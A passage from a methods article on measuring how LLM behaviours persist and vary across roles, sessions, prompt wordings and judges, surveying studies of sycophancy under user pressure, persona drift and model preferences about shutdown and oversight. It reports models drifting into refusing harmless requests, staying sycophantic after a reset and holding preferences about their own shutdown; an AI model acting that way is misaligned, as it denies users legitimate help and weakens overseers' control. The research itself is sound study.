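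Estimating the ratio precisely takes a lot of data. With 100 sessions in each arm, the ratio of 0.2 has a margin of error of about 0.24, so the true value could be zero or above 0.4. With 1,000 sessions, the margin falls to about 0.08. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the effect, since a difference that shrinks from 2 points to 1 gives the same 0.5 as one that shrinks from 50 to 25. It is safer to report both differences alongside the ratio.

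### Carryover and washout in medicine

Medical researchers usually treat persistence as a nuisance. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* describes the simplest crossover trial, in which some patients take treatment A and then B, and the others take B and then A. Each patient serves as their own comparison. But if A is a drug and B is a placebo, some of the drug's effect may last into the placebo period and make the placebo look effective. This influence of an earlier condition on measurements under a later one is called *carryover*.

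The usual remedy is a *washout*, a period without treatment that lets the first effect disappear. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* says its length should depend on scientific considerations such as the drug's half-life, the time in which half of it leaves the body. When doctors can't safely stop treatment, researchers may instead ignore the first measurements of each period. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* notes that this relies on untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. Trials often don't explain the length of their washouts. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* covers 18 drug trials with washouts of between one day and twelve weeks, and 16 gave no reason for the length.

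Neutral turns resemble the washout period in a drug trial, when the drug leaves the body, except that the text of a role stays in the context word for word however many turns follow. There is therefore no reason to assume that the role's effect must fade, or that ten turns are enough. Some programs shorten or summarise long conversations, and an experimenter has to switch this off or record it.

Deleting the instruction may not be enough either. A drug's effect can outlast its presence in the blood, which is why *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* suggests basing some washouts on how long the effect lasts. Similarly, a model's earlier replies can sustain a role after its instruction is deleted, as they did for the simulated traders that kept pursuing profit after their instruction changed.

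A fresh session removes carryover completely, except in products with a memory feature and with agents that leave files for the next session. To check for carryover in these cases, an experimenter can run the probe in fresh sessions before first using the role and again afterwards. If nothing carries over, the two rates should agree.

### Wrong answers after the user withdraws them

In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) tested whether a model recovers after a user has pushed it towards a wrong answer. The user suggested the answer, then claimed to be fairly sure of it, then insisted on it, and the model answered the question each time. The user then told the model twice to ignore this preference, the second time by asking it to reset the conversation and answer from factual knowledge only. The experiment covered seven open-weight models and used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA,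 which targets common misconceptions, and 500 from the harder MMLU-Pro.

The outcome was the probability that the model assigned to the wrong answer. It averaged 0.101 without any pressure and 0.404 after the pressure and the reset, a gap of 0.303. The gap was −0.007 in equally long conversations where the user only reminded the model to be factual, so conversation length doesn't explain the result.

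In another control, the user pressed for the correct answer instead. After the reset, the models gave that answer a probability of 0.755 and the wrong one 0.053. The pressure seems to have helped, since the published error rates imply that without it the models chose the correct answer at most 64 per cent of the time. The models still favour whichever answer the user pressed for after the reset, so pressure doesn't simply make them worse at the questions.

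Shnaidman also published the probabilities under pressure for each model, which serve as the immediate probe. For the four models in the main analysis, they give these retention ratios:

| | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Each model retained more on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because it was less sure of the answers there. A single ratio per model would hide this difference. The ratios are also hard to compare with those from neutral turns, because the turns in between included instructions to drop the answer, which should lower the ratio. In addition, the user was telling the model to "answer accordingly" while applying pressure, so the immediate figure includes plain obedience.

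Shnaidman removed the user's pressuring messages one at a time, strongest first, to find out which text produced the effect. This was done for five combinations of model and test with large gaps. The gap fell from 0.462 with all three messages to 0.408 without the strongest, and to 0.278 with only the mildest left. It disappeared (0.001) only when all three were gone. A single "I think the answer might be" message preserved 60 per cent of the gap, despite the later request to ignore it.

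Apologies and stronger instructions worked little better than the ordinary reset. By a strict standard, having the user admit they had been wrong and adding a warning to the system message each restored normal behaviour in 2 of the 14 combinations of model and test. Removing the conversation history restored it in all 14. One version of the removal was almost certain to work because it recreated the no-pressure prompt word for word, but another version kept the request to reset and worked just as well.

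Mere mention of the wrong answer may explain a good part of the effect, though Shnaidman rejects it as the explanation. When the earlier text said only that some people mention the answer, the gap was 0.165, more than half the gap under pressure. When the text called the answer incorrect, the gap was 0.072.

The model's own replies are another possible cause. The model had usually given the wrong answer itself before the reset, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stay consistent with its own words. Replacing those replies with only "Acknowledged", as Li and colleagues did in their experiment on earlier replies, would help separate the two.

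### Returning to small talk after a personal disclosure

*Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test with neutral turns. A language model played users who told a chatbot about themselves at four levels of depth, from public facts through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability. The user moved from the shallowest level to the deepest over seven turns, then returned to the shallowest for four more. In the comparison arm, the user stayed at the shallowest level for all eleven turns.

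Four chatbots each held 126 conversations of each kind, and a panel of three LLM judges scored their replies for 26 behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings or accepting the user's view of a situation. At the moment of deepest disclosure, scores for 38 of the 104 combinations of chatbot and behaviour differed clearly from those in the shallow conversations. After the four shallow turns, 30 of those 38 still differed clearly. The median retention ratio was 0.58.

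In one conversation, a user working on a project told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks, then talked only about schedules and requirements. When the user later needed to find the project's marking guide, the model advised what to do if the search set off another attack. In the shallow conversation, the model gave only scheduling advice.

This example also shows why the ratio is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had learned a fact about the user that was still relevant, so mentioning it again may have been good judgement rather than a manner carried over from earlier turns. To isolate the manner, the probe would have to be about something unrelated to the earlier disclosure, such as train times.

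Kwok and colleagues selected the 38 combinations because their differences were large at the seventh turn. Some of those differences were probably large by chance, so they would have shrunk later even if the underlying effects had not faded. To check, the researchers picked the effects using half of the simulated users and measured the decline in the other half. They repeated this 100 times with different halves, and the effects declined every time.

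Judging by fitted straight lines, Qwen3-32B retained 78 per cent of its differences after four turns, Gemma 3 27B 61 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 52 per cent and Phi-4 38 per cent. This looks like a ranking of how strongly the models hold on to the past, but each figure rests on whichever behaviours had changed in that model. A fair comparison would use the same behaviours for all four. (Three of the four models also served as the judges. Because the same judges scored both kinds of conversation, any constant leniency towards their own replies should cancel out.)

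Four shallow turns are too few to show when the effects would end. If the effects shrink by the same proportion each turn, a ratio of 0.58 after four turns implies a half-life of about five turns, and about a fifth of the effect would remain after twelve. If they shrink by the same amount each turn, nothing would remain after ten. The data fit either curve, so experimenters have to probe at several delays to choose a long enough interval.

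### Which behaviours persist

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) compared how persistent three behaviours are: refusal, sycophancy (following the user's stated confidence or doubt rather than the facts) and hallucination (defined broadly as any wrong answer). In each conversation, they asked one of three open-weight models a series of questions, with similar questions next to each other. They ran 100 conversations per model on each of six question sets.

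Their measure describes a conversation as a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't. The researchers add the probability that a reply with the behaviour follows another one with it to the probability that a reply without it follows another one without it. If the last reply makes no difference, the sum is 1. The excess over 1 has a simple meaning:

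sum − 1 = P(behaviour, given that the last reply showed it) − P(behaviour, given that the last reply did not)

On one set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, models refused 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and 33 per cent after complying, a gap of 57 points. The published figures give these gaps for all six sets:

| | Similar questions in a row | Questions shuffled | Same question, Llama 3.1 8B only |
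|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 points | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Simhi and colleagues conclude that refusal persists most and hallucination least, and that persistence depends on a coherent conversation. When they shuffled the questions so that the topic kept changing, the average gap fell from 31 points to 5 or 6.

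The gap between similar questions could also come from the questions themselves. If two neighbouring requests are both about weapons, a model would likely refuse both, even if it couldn't read its last reply. Shuffling separates such requests, so it would shrink the gap whether or not their own behaviour influenced the models.

The last column of the table controls for this by comparing replies to the same question after different preceding replies. Gaps remain, so the previous reply seems to matter, but they average only 10 points. The gap for refusal is also no longer clearly larger than the gap for sycophancy. This check covers one model and a smaller pool of questions, so it can't show how much of the 31 points comes from the questions, but it suggests that the first column overstates persistence considerably. An experimenter could also write the preceding reply by hand, as a refusal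 in half the sessions and as a helpful answer in the rest.

The most recent reply had by far the strongest influence, and replies two or three turns back added a little. When the conversation alternated between two topics, the results resembled those for shuffled questions. In a persistence test, a neutral turn on a new subject may therefore weaken an effect by changing the subject, regardless of the delay it adds. Experimenters can check this by using neutral turns on the same subject as the role in half the sessions and on unrelated subjects in the other half.

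The researchers tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four question sets and found similar results, with gaps between −1 and 40 points. They left out refusal because the companies' filters can block a harmful request.

The researchers also measured the angle between the models' average activations for replies with a behaviour and for replies without it. Behaviours with a wider angle persisted more (correlation 0.78), and the paper describes the model as geometrically trapped. But shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence while leaving the angles almost unchanged, so a wide angle is not enough to keep a model in a behaviour.

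### Personas that fade while the instruction stands

Experimenters can also keep the role in place throughout the conversation. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the ship's computer HAL 9000. The persona stayed in the system prompt for more than 100 rounds of conversation. In half of the dialogues, the user interviewed the character. In the others, the user made ordinary requests, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or an itinerary for Lyon. The researchers also ran both kinds of dialogue without a persona, as a control of equal length.

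At ten points in each dialogue, the researchers copied the conversation so far and added test questions to the copies. The models gradually fell out of character. In dialogues with ordinary requests, their scores for staying in character were clearly lower from the seventh round onwards. In the interviews, the drop was clear only in the final rounds. The two kinds of dialogue differed in the same way when they had the same number of words.

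On a personality questionnaire, the models' answers moved away from the character's profile and towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also counted combinations of words that distinguish replies with a persona from replies without one, and found 41 per cent fewer at the end than at the start. The models at first answered more harmful requests with a persona than without one, but this difference also shrank.

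During the interviews, the models with personas refused more and more harmless requests. This doesn't fit a simple return to the default, because without personas the models had refused fewer of these requests from the start. A count of refusals also doesn't distinguish those that dropped the character from those that stayed in it. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, dropped the character when it answered a question about crack cocaine with "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant". Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the teenager Juno, stayed in character when it declined to look up Minnie Mouse's address, saying she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

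Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing conversation dilutes the persona's description, but the difference between the two kinds of dialogue indicates that length isn't the only cause. The ordinary requests are things people ask an assistant, and a few, such as "Who made you?" and "What data can you access?", invite the model to answer as one. Such requests call for behaviour that competes with the persona, even though they may look neutral.

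Repeating the instruction should help if distance is the problem. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns and had LLM judges rate the student's symptoms throughout. Compared with no intervention, repeating the whole persona at intervals reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 per cent, and a two-sentence reminder by 22 to 27 per cent. A tailored instruction naming the symptoms that had become too weak or too strong reduced it by 87 per cent.

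This suggests that distance from the instruction explains only part of the fading, but the test was mild. Each repetition applied to a single reply and then disappeared from the text, while the judges rated two of the student's replies at a time. The tailored instruction had an advantage because it was based on the judges' ratings, so it directly targeted the score. Leins and colleagues ran no conversations without a persona, so their data can't show whether the student was drifting towards the model's default or somewhere else.

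### Interpreting persistence and decay

Persistence within a session is weak evidence of a trait. If A still objects to 65 per cent of plans after ten neutral turns, it may only be imitating its earlier replies. The experimenter can test this by deleting the turns in which A played the role, keeping the neutral ones, and probing again. If the rate falls to the level seen in conversations without a role, the deleted text caused the persistence. The experimenter can then delete only the instruction, only A's replies or only the partner's messages to find out which part mattered.

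Decay is just as ambiguous. If the rate falls from 70 to 30 per cent, A may hold the role only weakly, or the neutral turns may have drawn it back towards its assistant habits. The arm without a role shows whether unit conversions change the behaviour of a model that never had the role, but it can't separate these explanations, because a model already acting as an assistant has little room to become more like one. A better comparison uses two kinds of neutral turn of equal length, such as practical requests and casual talk about films. If the critic role fades only during the requests, the requests are a more likely cause than the passing of time.

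A model could still have a characteristic level of criticism to which it returns. To look for one, an experimenter can start from opposite sides, making the model a harsh critic in some sessions and an enthusiastic supporter in others. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of plans to which each model objects:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | 40% | 15% |
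| No role, after 30 neutral turns | 40% | 15% |
| Critic, immediately | 80% | 60% |
| Critic, after 30 neutral turns | 42% | 18% |
| Supporter, immediately | 20% | 5% |
| Supporter, after 30 neutral turns | 38% | 13% |

A's objection rate returns to about 40 per cent after both the critic and supporter roles, and B's returns to about 15 per cent. Leftover text from the roles can't explain this, because it would keep each model's rate higher after the critic role than after the supporter role. A also objects more than B in a fresh session and while either role is active. Together, these results would be good evidence that A is the more critical model, at least for these two roles and this kind of plan.

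The neutral turns could still cause part of the pattern, so the experimenter should run the test with both kinds of neutral turn. If A settled at 40 per cent after practical requests but at 15 per cent after an equally long conversation about films, the 40 per cent figure would describe only how A behaves after practical requests.

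## Repeated sessions and how much of the variation belongs to the model

A single session can't show whether a behaviour would recur. Suppose A raises nine objections in its only session as critic and B raises six. If each model's count typically varies by about two from session to session, two equally critical models would differ by three or more about three times in ten. Cox's dialogues were each held only once, so they couldn't rule out this kind of chance variation. In TeamBench, a team's rank under one seed hardly predicted its rank under another.

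Repeating a condition gives an estimate of its average and of how widely sessions vary around it. More sessions make the estimate of the average more precise, but they don't reduce the spread, which is part of the behaviour. A critic that averages nine objections per session may nearly always raise between eight and ten, or it may raise anything from none to twenty.

Repetition also separates interactions from noise, as it does for the relationship effects in a round-robin. For this reason, Anand (2026) collected every judgement three times in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of how finely LLM judges can tell chatbots apart.

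Each repeated request has to produce a new reply from the model. When Anand first repeated the requests, 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgements were exact copies, because the service that passed on the requests had stored the earlier replies. These copies would have made the judges look perfectly consistent. An experimenter can detect stored replies by recording the identifier that comes with each reply.

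### Splitting the variation into parts

A variance model writes each session's score as a sum of contributions. For model m in role r, with wording w of the role's instruction, topic t and session k:

y(m,r,w,t,k) = μ + M(m) + R(r) + MR(m,r) + W(w) + T(t) + e(m,r,w,t,k)

- μ is the overall mean.
- M(m) is how far model m lies from the average model across all the roles.
- R(r) is how far role r moves the average model.
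- MR(m,r) is the interaction of model and role.
- W(w) is the effect of one wording compared with other wordings of the same role.
- T(t) is the effect of the topic.
- e is session noise, the variation that remains when everything else stays the same.

A fuller version would add the partner effects of the social relations model and let each language model react differently to each wording and topic. An experimenter who uses only one wording per role can't separate the effect of the wording (W) from the effect of the role (R).

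Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In a balanced design the variances of the parts add up to the total, so each part has a share. Writing V for variance:

share due to the model = V(M) / [V(M) + V(R) + V(MR) + V(W) + V(T) + V(e)]

The *intraclass correlation* is a more general measure of the same kind. It sorts the scores into groups and gives the share of variance that lies between the groups:

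intraclass correlation = V(between groups) / [V(between groups) + V(within groups)]

The intraclass correlation is the expected correlation between two sessions picked from the same group. If each group holds one model's sessions in one role, a high value means that the behaviour is repeatable within a role. If each group instead holds one model's sessions in all roles, a high value means that the models differ consistently.

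### Highly repeatable, but barely due to the model

In this invented example, A and B discuss one topic with one wording per role. The table shows their average numbers of objections:

| | As proposer | As critic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 | 13 | 8 |
| Model B | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 12 | 7.5 |

In every cell the session counts have a standard deviation of 1, so the noise variance is also 1. The two models' averages lie 0.5 on either side of 7.5, which gives a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

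| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.25 | 1.1% |
| Role | 20.25 | 93.1% |
| Model × role | 0.25 | 1.1% |
| Session noise | 1.00 | 4.6% |

With sessions grouped by model and role, the intraclass correlation is 20.75 / 21.75 = 0.95, so anyone who reruns A as critic will get close to 13 objections again. The model accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation, so it would be a mistake to treat this consistency as a trait of A.

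Readers can make the same mistake with a published figure. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning with rules that have exceptions, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.949 for accuracy scores across 20 random seeds. The analysis grouped the scores by test configuration, so the figure shows that another set of seeds would give similar results. It doesn't measure how much of the variation comes from differences between the eight models tested.

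The difference between the models can matter even when the model's share of the variance is small. In the critic role alone, A raises two more objections than B on average, and the model accounts for half of the variance (1 out of 2). A would raise more objections than B in about nine out of ten pairs of sessions. The model's share of the variance across the whole table is tiny because the two roles are so different, and adding an even more extreme role would shrink it further without changing A or B. The share therefore depends on the roles tested as well as on the models.

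### These roles, or roles in general

The precision of a comparison also depends on whether its conclusion concerns only the roles tested. According to *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research*, a factor is *random* if its levels are a sample from a larger set to which researchers want to generalise, and *fixed* if they have included every level or don't want to generalise beyond those they tested.

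Suppose the team ran 100 sessions in each cell of the example. A raises one more objection than B, averaged over the two roles. If the roles are fixed, only session noise makes this difference uncertain, and the standard error of the difference is 0.1. The team can therefore be confident that A objects more than B on average across these two roles.

If the roles are random, the evidence consists of two differences, 0 as proposer and 2 as critic. Their average is still 1, but its standard error is also 1. With only two roles, the estimate of how much the difference varies between roles is so imprecise that the 95 per cent margin of error is nearly 13 objections in either direction. A million more sessions with the same two roles would barely change that margin. Only more roles would reduce it, and they would have to resemble a fair sample of the roles people assign.

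In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because researchers aren't interested in one particular phrasing, but treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to all models. A company that will use a model only as a critic can likewise treat its roles as fixed. Someone who writes that "A is a sceptical model" is making a claim about roles in general, and so needs to treat roles as random.

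### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed *generalizability theory* in the 1960s to find out how far a measurement would hold under other conditions, such as a different examiner or a different set of questions. A *generalizability study* estimates the variance of each part. A *decision study* then uses those variances to predict how reliable other designs would be. For comparing models across random roles, the main coefficient is:

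G = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MR)/n(r) + V(e)/(n(r) × n(s))]

n(r) is the number of roles and n(s) is the number of sessions per role. A coefficient near 1 means that new roles and new sessions would rank the models in nearly the same way. V(R) is missing because a role that raises every model's score equally doesn't affect their order. *Medical education assessment* explains that researchers who care about the scores themselves, not just the ranking, also have to count V(R) as error.

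Suppose V(M) and V(MR) are both 1 and V(e) is 4. One session in one role gives a coefficient of 0.17. A hundred sessions in that role raise it to 0.49, but dividing the same 100 sessions equally among four roles raises it to 0.78. With a single role, the coefficient cannot exceed V(M) / [V(M) + V(MR)], which is 0.5 here, because adding sessions doesn't reduce V(MR).

Anand found a ceiling of this kind with judges in place of roles. The study collected 350,000 scores for chatbots' answers to several sets of questions. On MT-Bench, a widely used set, the coefficient for a single judge drawn from a panel of nine could not exceed 0.60 however many questions the judge scored, because judges disagreed about which chatbots were better. With 30 questions, it would take 25 judges to reach 0.80. The ceiling depends on the panel, though. Anand had included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one,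 and with only the six current models the ceiling was 0.798 and five judges were enough.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied the theory to how researchers ask questions. Hung asked eight models for their preferences on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. The study used five methods, including a choice between two outcomes and a request for an exchange rate, and repeated each five times. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the main analysis covers the other five. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6 per cent depended on the method. Simulated data with no effect of method gave 28 per cent on average, so chance can explain only part of this.

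The coefficient for a model's preferences was 0.05 with one method and one run, and 0.35 with five of each. Doubling the runs would raise it to 0.38, and doubling the methods to 0.52. Hung calculates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 methods. That projection assumes new methods would differ as much as these five did, but the five were not a random sample. Two of them agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), while methods of different kinds hardly agreed. Despite the low average coefficient, the models differed consistently in their attitude to human oversight whichever method Hung used.

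### Trait, state and error

Latent state-trait theory comes from the study of people measured on several occasions. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* gives the definitions. A person's *state* is their expected score in a particular situation, and their *trait* is their expected score as a person, averaged over situations. An observed score then has three parts:

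score = trait + (state − trait) + error

The share of variance due to the trait is called *consistency*, and that due to the middle term is called *occasion-specificity*. *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models* shows that the two add up to reliability. A score can therefore be highly reliable even if the trait accounts for almost none of its variance. In the example of A and B, consistency is 1.1 per cent, occasion-specificity is 94.3 per cent and reliability is 95.4 per cent.

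The middle term combines the effect that a situation has on everyone with each person's own reaction to it. Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, explain that researchers can separate the two only by measuring everyone in the same predefined situations. In their study, 425 people reported their negative emotions online and offline, on two occasions about eleven days apart. Role rotation measures every model in the same roles, which splits the 94.3 per cent into 93.1 for role and 1.1 for the interaction.

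Psychologists estimate error by asking several questions about the same thing, but an experimenter can estimate a language model's error by rerunning it on the same text. Tinhof and Mayer's full statistical model is harder to apply, because they recommend 300 to 500 participants and studies rarely compare more than a few dozen language models. Such studies can still divide variation into trait, state and error, but they usually have to estimate these parts with the simpler variance model above.

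Harry and Feng used these ideas to measure how much more consistent their simulated people were than real ones. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, with each post from a different forum and scored for five personality traits. Differences between people accounted for about 1 per cent of the variance. When a language model played the same people from fixed personas, the figure was 91 per cent. The remaining 99 per cent among the real users includes noise as well as the effects of the forum, so it doesn't show that people have no traits. Harry and Feng also warn that a simulation could match the real intraclass correlation even if all its characters reacted to each forum in the same way, so the interaction between character and forum has to be estimated separately.

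### Personality prompts and roles in one experiment

Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, divided up the variation in an experiment that crossed personality, role and style. GPT-5.2 held ten-turn dialogues with another language-model agent. Its prompt either described one of the Big Five personality traits or named no trait. The Neuroticism prompt read, "You are anxious, self-pitying, tense, touchy, unstable, and worrying." The model played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there, and was asked for an emotional style, a rational style or neither. The researchers ran 20 dialogues for each of the 54 combinations in both English and Japanese, giving 1,080 dialogues in each language. Gemini 2.5 Flash then scored how strongly GPT-5.2 expressed each trait in each dialogue.

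The effect size in the table, omega squared, estimates the share of the variation in scores that a factor accounts for. The figures cover English dialogues with no style instruction. Each row compares the prompt for that trait with no personality prompt, across the three roles. The last column is what the other three leave over:

| Trait scored | Personality prompt | Role | Prompt × role | Remainder |
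|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.122 | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.200 | 0.50 |
| Extraversion | 0.291 | 0.245 | 0.000 | 0.46 |
| Agreeableness | 0.053 | 0.077 | 0.019 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.926 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

Role mattered more than the personality prompt for Openness but hardly mattered for Neuroticism. For Conscientiousness, the interaction between role and prompt was the largest of the three effects, so the result of asking for an organised, reliable speaker depended on the role. The remaining variation is between dialogues with identical prompts and includes any inconsistency in the judge. It is largest for Agreeableness, which is also the trait on which ratings from Gemini and a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, correlated least (0.50, compared with 0.90 for Neuroticism).

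These shares, like those of A and B, depend on the conditions in the experiment. When Nagao and colleagues included the dialogues with emotional and rational styles, the order for Openness reversed, and the personality prompt accounted for more of the variation (0.305) than role did (0.247). Style accounted for 0.408 of the variation in Conscientiousness there, and the prompt describing the trait for 0.069. The 0.926 for Neuroticism also reflects an extreme prompt. A milder one, such as "you worry now and then", would probably have produced a smaller share.

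Changing the model's role here also changes the task and the other agent's role. Only the salesperson and the customer discuss a purchase, and Nagao and colleagues acknowledge that the task may explain part of the effect. The comparison would have been cleaner if the salesperson and the chat partner had both talked about microwave ovens.

GPT-5.2 generated every dialogue, so the analysis has no term for the model or for its interaction with role. The experiment separates the effects of role and prompted personality, but it can't show whether GPT-5.2 differs from any other model. If GPT-5.2 sounds agreeable in all 54 combinations, that tendency is part of the overall mean and adds nothing to any of the shares of the variation.

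### Separating wording from sampling noise

To find out how much the wording of a prompt matters, an experimenter needs several wordings and several runs of each. Two studies from 2026 show what happens when an experimenter uses fewer of either.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed test questions without changing the right answer, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks. They tested eight models and divided the variance in correct answers between the question and the changes to the prompt. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases.

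The study ran each version of a question only once. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 70 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. Its answers to the same question would still differ between versions, and the calculation would attribute nearly all of the variance to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues therefore describe their figure as an upper limit. The 63 per cent also counts any change of order, even when two nearly equal models swap places. Correlations between the rankings are more informative because they measure how much the order changed. Adding quotation marks or line breaks to questions without worked examples gave rankings that correlated at only 0.63 to 0.67 with the originals, while splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.87 to 0.91.

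With repeated runs, the noise can be subtracted:

V(W) = variance of the wordings' averages − V(e) / number of runs per wording

This correction can be large. If a model hedges in 30 per cent of sessions and researchers test each wording in 20 sessions, the hedging rates for the wordings will have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points from chance alone.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the two sources separately. They gave twelve models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as trust, religion and abortion. They asked each question ten times with different random seeds and one fixed prompt, and then with 30 versions of the prompt in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. For each model and question they calculated:

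noise-to-signal ratio = (standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation between models' averages

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that had usable answers, and reached 5.56 in the worst case. In those 49 pairs, one answer to one prompt is a poor guide to how a model differs from the rest. The ratio is larger because it adds the two standard deviations directly. The usual method takes the square root of the sum of their squares, which might bring some of the 49 below 1. The ratio also describes only single answers, and an average over 30 prompts is much more precise and could distinguish models that a single answer can't.

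The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show why variation across runs and variation across prompts need separate estimates. Its answers were identical across the ten runs, because the researchers used settings meant to remove randomness. Those runs alone would have suggested a firm opinion, but on the question about homosexuality, 25 of the 29 other prompts produced a different answer from the reference prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad also note that, for models they could access only through a company's servers, the variation across seeds is a lower limit on the true noise.

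Wording can matter even when its main effect is close to zero. In Messing's analysis of safety ratings by three LLM judges, wording by itself contributed less than 0.5 per cent of the variance in the average rating, but the interaction of wording and judge contributed 12.4 per cent. Rephrasing an instruction made some judges stricter and others more lenient, and these shifts largely cancelled out. An experiment on roles could miss such an interaction if it averaged over models before comparing wordings.

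### Errors that more sessions don't remove

A large experiment can still give a precise but wrong answer, and one way to do so is to count turns as independent observations. A team that runs 100 sessions of 20 turns has 2,000 turns, but these are no more independent than the 72 messages in Cox's dialogues. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which deals with repeated runs on the same programming problem, gives a correction that also applies to turns within a session:

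design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ρ

R is the number of turns per session and ρ is the intraclass correlation of turns within a session. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 6.7. The 2,000 turns carry about as much information as 300 independent ones, and the true margin of error is 2.6 times the naive one. The simplest remedy is to give each session a single score, as Nagao and colleagues did with each dialogue. If the analysis includes both speakers' scores, the experimenter should treat the whole conversation as the unit, because the speakers influence each other.

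LLM judges can favour text that resembles their own. If the judge comes from the same family as model A, part of A's apparent trait may be the judge's preference. Nagao and colleagues avoided this by having a Google model judge an OpenAI model. When the experiment includes models from every major company, there may be no judge from an unrelated family. Every judge should then score every model, so that the experimenter can estimate the interaction between model and judge and check whether the result holds when each judge is removed in turn.

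Judges from the same model family are not fully independent. Among five open-weight judges, Anand found that disagreements were 2.17 times as large between families as within them. Judges can also agree and all be wrong, so people need to score a sample of the transcripts as well. A single judge may also score the same transcript differently on a second reading. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) finds that repeating a judgement makes it more reliable, but the benefit tails off after about 20 repeats. Scoring some transcripts several times shows how much of the apparent variation between sessions comes from the judge.

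A judge may also score the role instead of the conduct. If a message is labeled "critic", the judge may read a neutral question as an attack because it expects one, or call a harsh message mild "for a critic", which would hide the role's effect. Researchers can address both errors by removing the names of models and roles before scoring, and by asking about specific acts, such as how many separate flaws a message points out, instead of how critical the speaker is.

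A judge can still infer some roles after the labels are removed, since a message that lists five flaws obviously comes from a critic. An experimenter can at least measure the labels' effect by having the judge score the same transcripts twice, once with correct labels and once with swapped ones. Any consistent change in the scores comes from the labels, because the text is identical. If the judge compares two transcripts side by side, their order needs counterbalancing. In Anand's comparisons, a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge read its answer first.

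Finally, if A's sessions as proposer ran in May and its sessions as critic in July, an unannounced update to the model would look like an effect of the role. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded the date of their queries, compared the commercial models' answers with later ones, and saw no drift. Nagao and colleagues used a dated version of GPT-5.2, which is a safer approach when a company offers dated versions. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can keep a copy of the parameters.

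Shuffling the sessions spreads the effect of an update across all the conditions, as does Hung's method of running every combination once before repeating any. Running the same small set of sessions at the start and end of the experiment directly checks for drift. An update to the judge can also change every score, so it is best to save all the transcripts and score them together at the end, in random order, with one version of the judge.
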